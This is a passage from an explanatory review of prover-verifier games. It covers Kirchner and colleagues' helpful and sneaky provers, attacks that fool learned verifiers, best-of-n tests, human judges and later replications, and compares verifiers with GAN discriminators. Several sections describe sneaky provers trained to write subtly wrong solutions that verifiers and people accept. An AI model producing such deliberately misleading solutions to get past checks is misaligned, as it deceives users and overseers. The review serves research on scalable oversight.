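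These results are best read as a rough estimate of how many training steps an attacker needs to fool the verifier. That number has to be high enough for the verifier's intended use, and for the larger verifier we know only that it exceeds 8,000. An attacker that fooled the verifier with one wrong solution in 20 would normally count as having failed, even though the verifier's users might find that error rate unacceptable. All three attackers learned by reinforcement learning, so they may have missed the same exploits. Kirchner and colleagues know of no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

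### Choosing the best of n solutions

Another of their tests needs no new training. The verifier scores n solutions to a problem, and the researchers check whether the highest-scoring one is correct. If the prover is right 90 per cent of the time, a random choice would be too, so the result would mostly measure the prover. Kirchner and colleagues removed this effect by giving the verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so that a random choice is right half the time. They drew up to 2,560 solutions per test problem from the helpful prover and left out problems that had too few of either kind.

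The test gets harder as n grows, because a single overrated wrong solution is enough to cause a failure. Suppose the verifier scores one in every 1,000 wrong solutions above every correct one. If half the solutions in a batch are wrong, the chance that it contains such a solution is about 0.5 per cent for a batch of 10 and 39 per cent for a batch of 1,000. Choosing from a large batch is therefore a mild attack on the verifier, even though the helpful prover isn't trying to write wrong solutions.

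Accuracy on this balanced test rose over the rounds. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round's prover, so part of the rise could have come from later provers making mistakes that were easier to recognise.

Good selection doesn't guarantee resistance to attack. The verifiers from iterative goodharting also improved on this test, but they did not consistently become harder for SRC and CGC attackers to fool.

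### People with 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that people could check, and a test with another model cannot show whether people can. In the main study, 75 people judged solutions from the helpful prover at the end of each round, from the prover before training, and from a prover trained only for correct answers. They had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each person received a balanced, randomly assigned set of correct and incorrect solutions, worked for at most four hours, and never learned which judgements were right. The team removed four people whose results were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

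People judged solutions more accurately and quickly over the rounds. By the end, the helpful prover solved many more problems than before training, and its solutions were about as easy to judge. Solutions from the prover trained only for correct answers became harder to judge as training continued. Training against the verifier therefore seems to have kept solutions about as clear as they were at the start, rather than making them clearer, while the prover became more accurate.

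The study would have some weaknesses even without the time limit. The team asked people to judge the whole solution but labeled solutions by their final answers, so anyone who rejected a solution with the right answer because of a faulty step was presumably marked wrong. The team also left out about a third of the problems in each round because the prover's sampled solutions to them were all correct or all incorrect. The remaining problems may have changed as the prover improved, which would make the rounds harder to compare.

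The evidence about the sneaky prover is much weaker, because it comes only from the pilot study with ten people. With one minute per solution, they recognised most of the wrong ones, but their accuracy fell in later rounds. They judged the rounds in order, so the measured fall is too small if they improved with practice and too large if they got tired.

If the fall is real, the training keeps the helpful prover's solutions easy for people to judge, but it also produces a sneaky prover whose mistakes are harder for them to find. So even if the verifier becomes harder to fool, people reading the same solutions may not. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky solutions to train models that help people find errors.

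### Replications and harder tasks

Kim and Lee reproduced the ordinary game with small open models, again on grade-school mathematics. They stopped training in the fourth round because the sneaky prover still hadn't reached the helpful prover's score after eight passes through the data. The verifier may have become sound, or the sneaky prover may have been too weak, since the helpful prover solved few of the test problems. They didn't train new attackers to find out which explanation was right.

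An example from their decoupled game shows why it helps to read the solutions as well as the scores. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's solution gives 42 books for the first day, calculates 3 × 42 = 126 for the second, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A verifier can tell them apart only by doing the missing addition itself. The faithful solution is much shorter than it was before training, but arguably harder to check. This is only one published example and may not be typical.

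Hammond and Adam-Day tried a harder task, deciding whether a Python program does what its description requires. They had GPT-4o-mini insert subtle bugs into correct human-written programs, usually by changing only a few characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and both trained for eight rounds on their own earlier conversations. In the best versions of the game, where the verifier could question one or two provers over several turns, its test accuracy was about 11 per cent higher than that of a verifier trained alone.

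They also measured consistent failures by having the verifier judge each test program ten times and counting the programs it misjudged every time. This count can distinguish between verifiers with the same average accuracy. A verifier that makes errors independently at random 10 per cent of the time will almost never misjudge a program ten times in a row, while one that always fails on the same 10 per cent of programs will misjudge all of them every time, and a prover could exploit those failures reliably. Most versions of the game had fewer consistent failures than the verifier trained alone.

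Some of the game's lead in accuracy came from a weak baseline, the verifier trained alone. The training data included only conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly, which reinforced an early tendency to reject too many programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the guesses with the true labels, the baseline became much more accurate, while the effect on the interactive versions was small and mixed. As with GAN variants, the size of the improvement depends on how well the baseline was trained. Hammond and Adam-Day also didn't train a new attacker against a frozen verifier.

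More recent work uses much harder questions but does not train the models for the game. *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines whether a verifier's verdict can separate reliable answers from those a system should withhold. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) used questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam. They report that answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, they told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. Nobody seems to have repeated Kirchner and colleagues' combination of new attackers, balanced selection and human judges on a harder task.

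Zhang and colleagues' theory provides a way to establish soundness without relying on failed attacks. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 20 requirements, and a reviewer checks one of them at random against fixed records. If the schedule breaks any requirement, the check has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding the fault, whatever the language model writes in the schedule's defence. After 59 such checks, the chance of accepting a bad schedule is below 5 per cent. More checks also give a good schedule more chances to fail. If the reviewer wrongly fails 1 per cent of checks, a good schedule passes all 59 only 55 per cent of the time. A learned verifier has no such bound, because nobody knows how likely it is to miss an error against every possible prover.

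### Is the judge useful after training?

A judge that has learned something real should be useful once training ends. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, tested this for GANs by using the trained discriminator to discard some of the generator's images. For an optimal discriminator,

D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = p_data(x) / p_gen(x)

An image with a D of 0.75 is therefore three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output. If the highest ratio for any image is 6, the program keeps this image with probability 3/6, and it keeps an image with a D of 0.5, which has a ratio of 1, with probability 1/6. In the ideal case, the remaining images follow the real distribution exactly.

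The method can't help a perfect generator, because D would be 0.5 for every image, so every ratio, including the highest, would be 1 and the program would keep all the images. Real GANs are far from perfect when training stops. Azadi and colleagues suggest that training may end too early, and that it may be easier for a network to distinguish two distributions than to produce the right one.

On artificial data made up of 25 clusters of points, selection raised the share of good samples from 70 to 90 per cent without losing any clusters. On ImageNet, it lowered the FID of an improved GAN from 14.79 to 13.57. To do this, the team trained an extra layer on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images to convert the discriminator's scores into probabilities. Almost 99 per cent of images then had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being kept, so the team shifted the scores to accept more. *Optimal Budgeted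 Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) lists several later sampling methods that grew out of this one and describes them as requiring a lot of computation.

Selecting solutions with a verifier is simpler than selecting images with a GAN's discriminator, because the verifier's label is correctness. A GAN has to produce each kind of image in the right proportion, so keeping only the highest-scoring images would distort the distribution. Someone who wants the answer to a problem needs only one correct solution, and can take the one with the highest score. The discriminator's ratio also depends on the generator. If an image makes up 10 per cent of the real data, its ratio is 0.5 for a generator that produces it 20 per cent of the time and 2 for one that produces it 5 per cent of the time. A correct solution stays correct whichever prover writes it, although a learned verifier may misjudge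 solutions in an unfamiliar style.

Current systems use trained verifiers to screen proofs. The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) was trained on expert labels of proofs and with rewards for sound analysis. It checks each proof eight times, and the system accepts only proofs that pass every check. On held-out proofs, the verifier scored 82.1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, well above GPT-5.5.

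Kirchner and colleagues' verifier would need calibrating before it could accept or reject a single solution. It was trained on comparisons between solutions to the same problem, so the same score on an easy problem and a hard one may not mean the same chance of being correct. Developers could convert the scores to probabilities using solutions already labeled correct or incorrect, much as Azadi and colleagues did with their extra layer. Those solutions would have to include some from sneaky provers, because a threshold set using only honest mistakes could be far too low to reject solutions written to fool the verifier.
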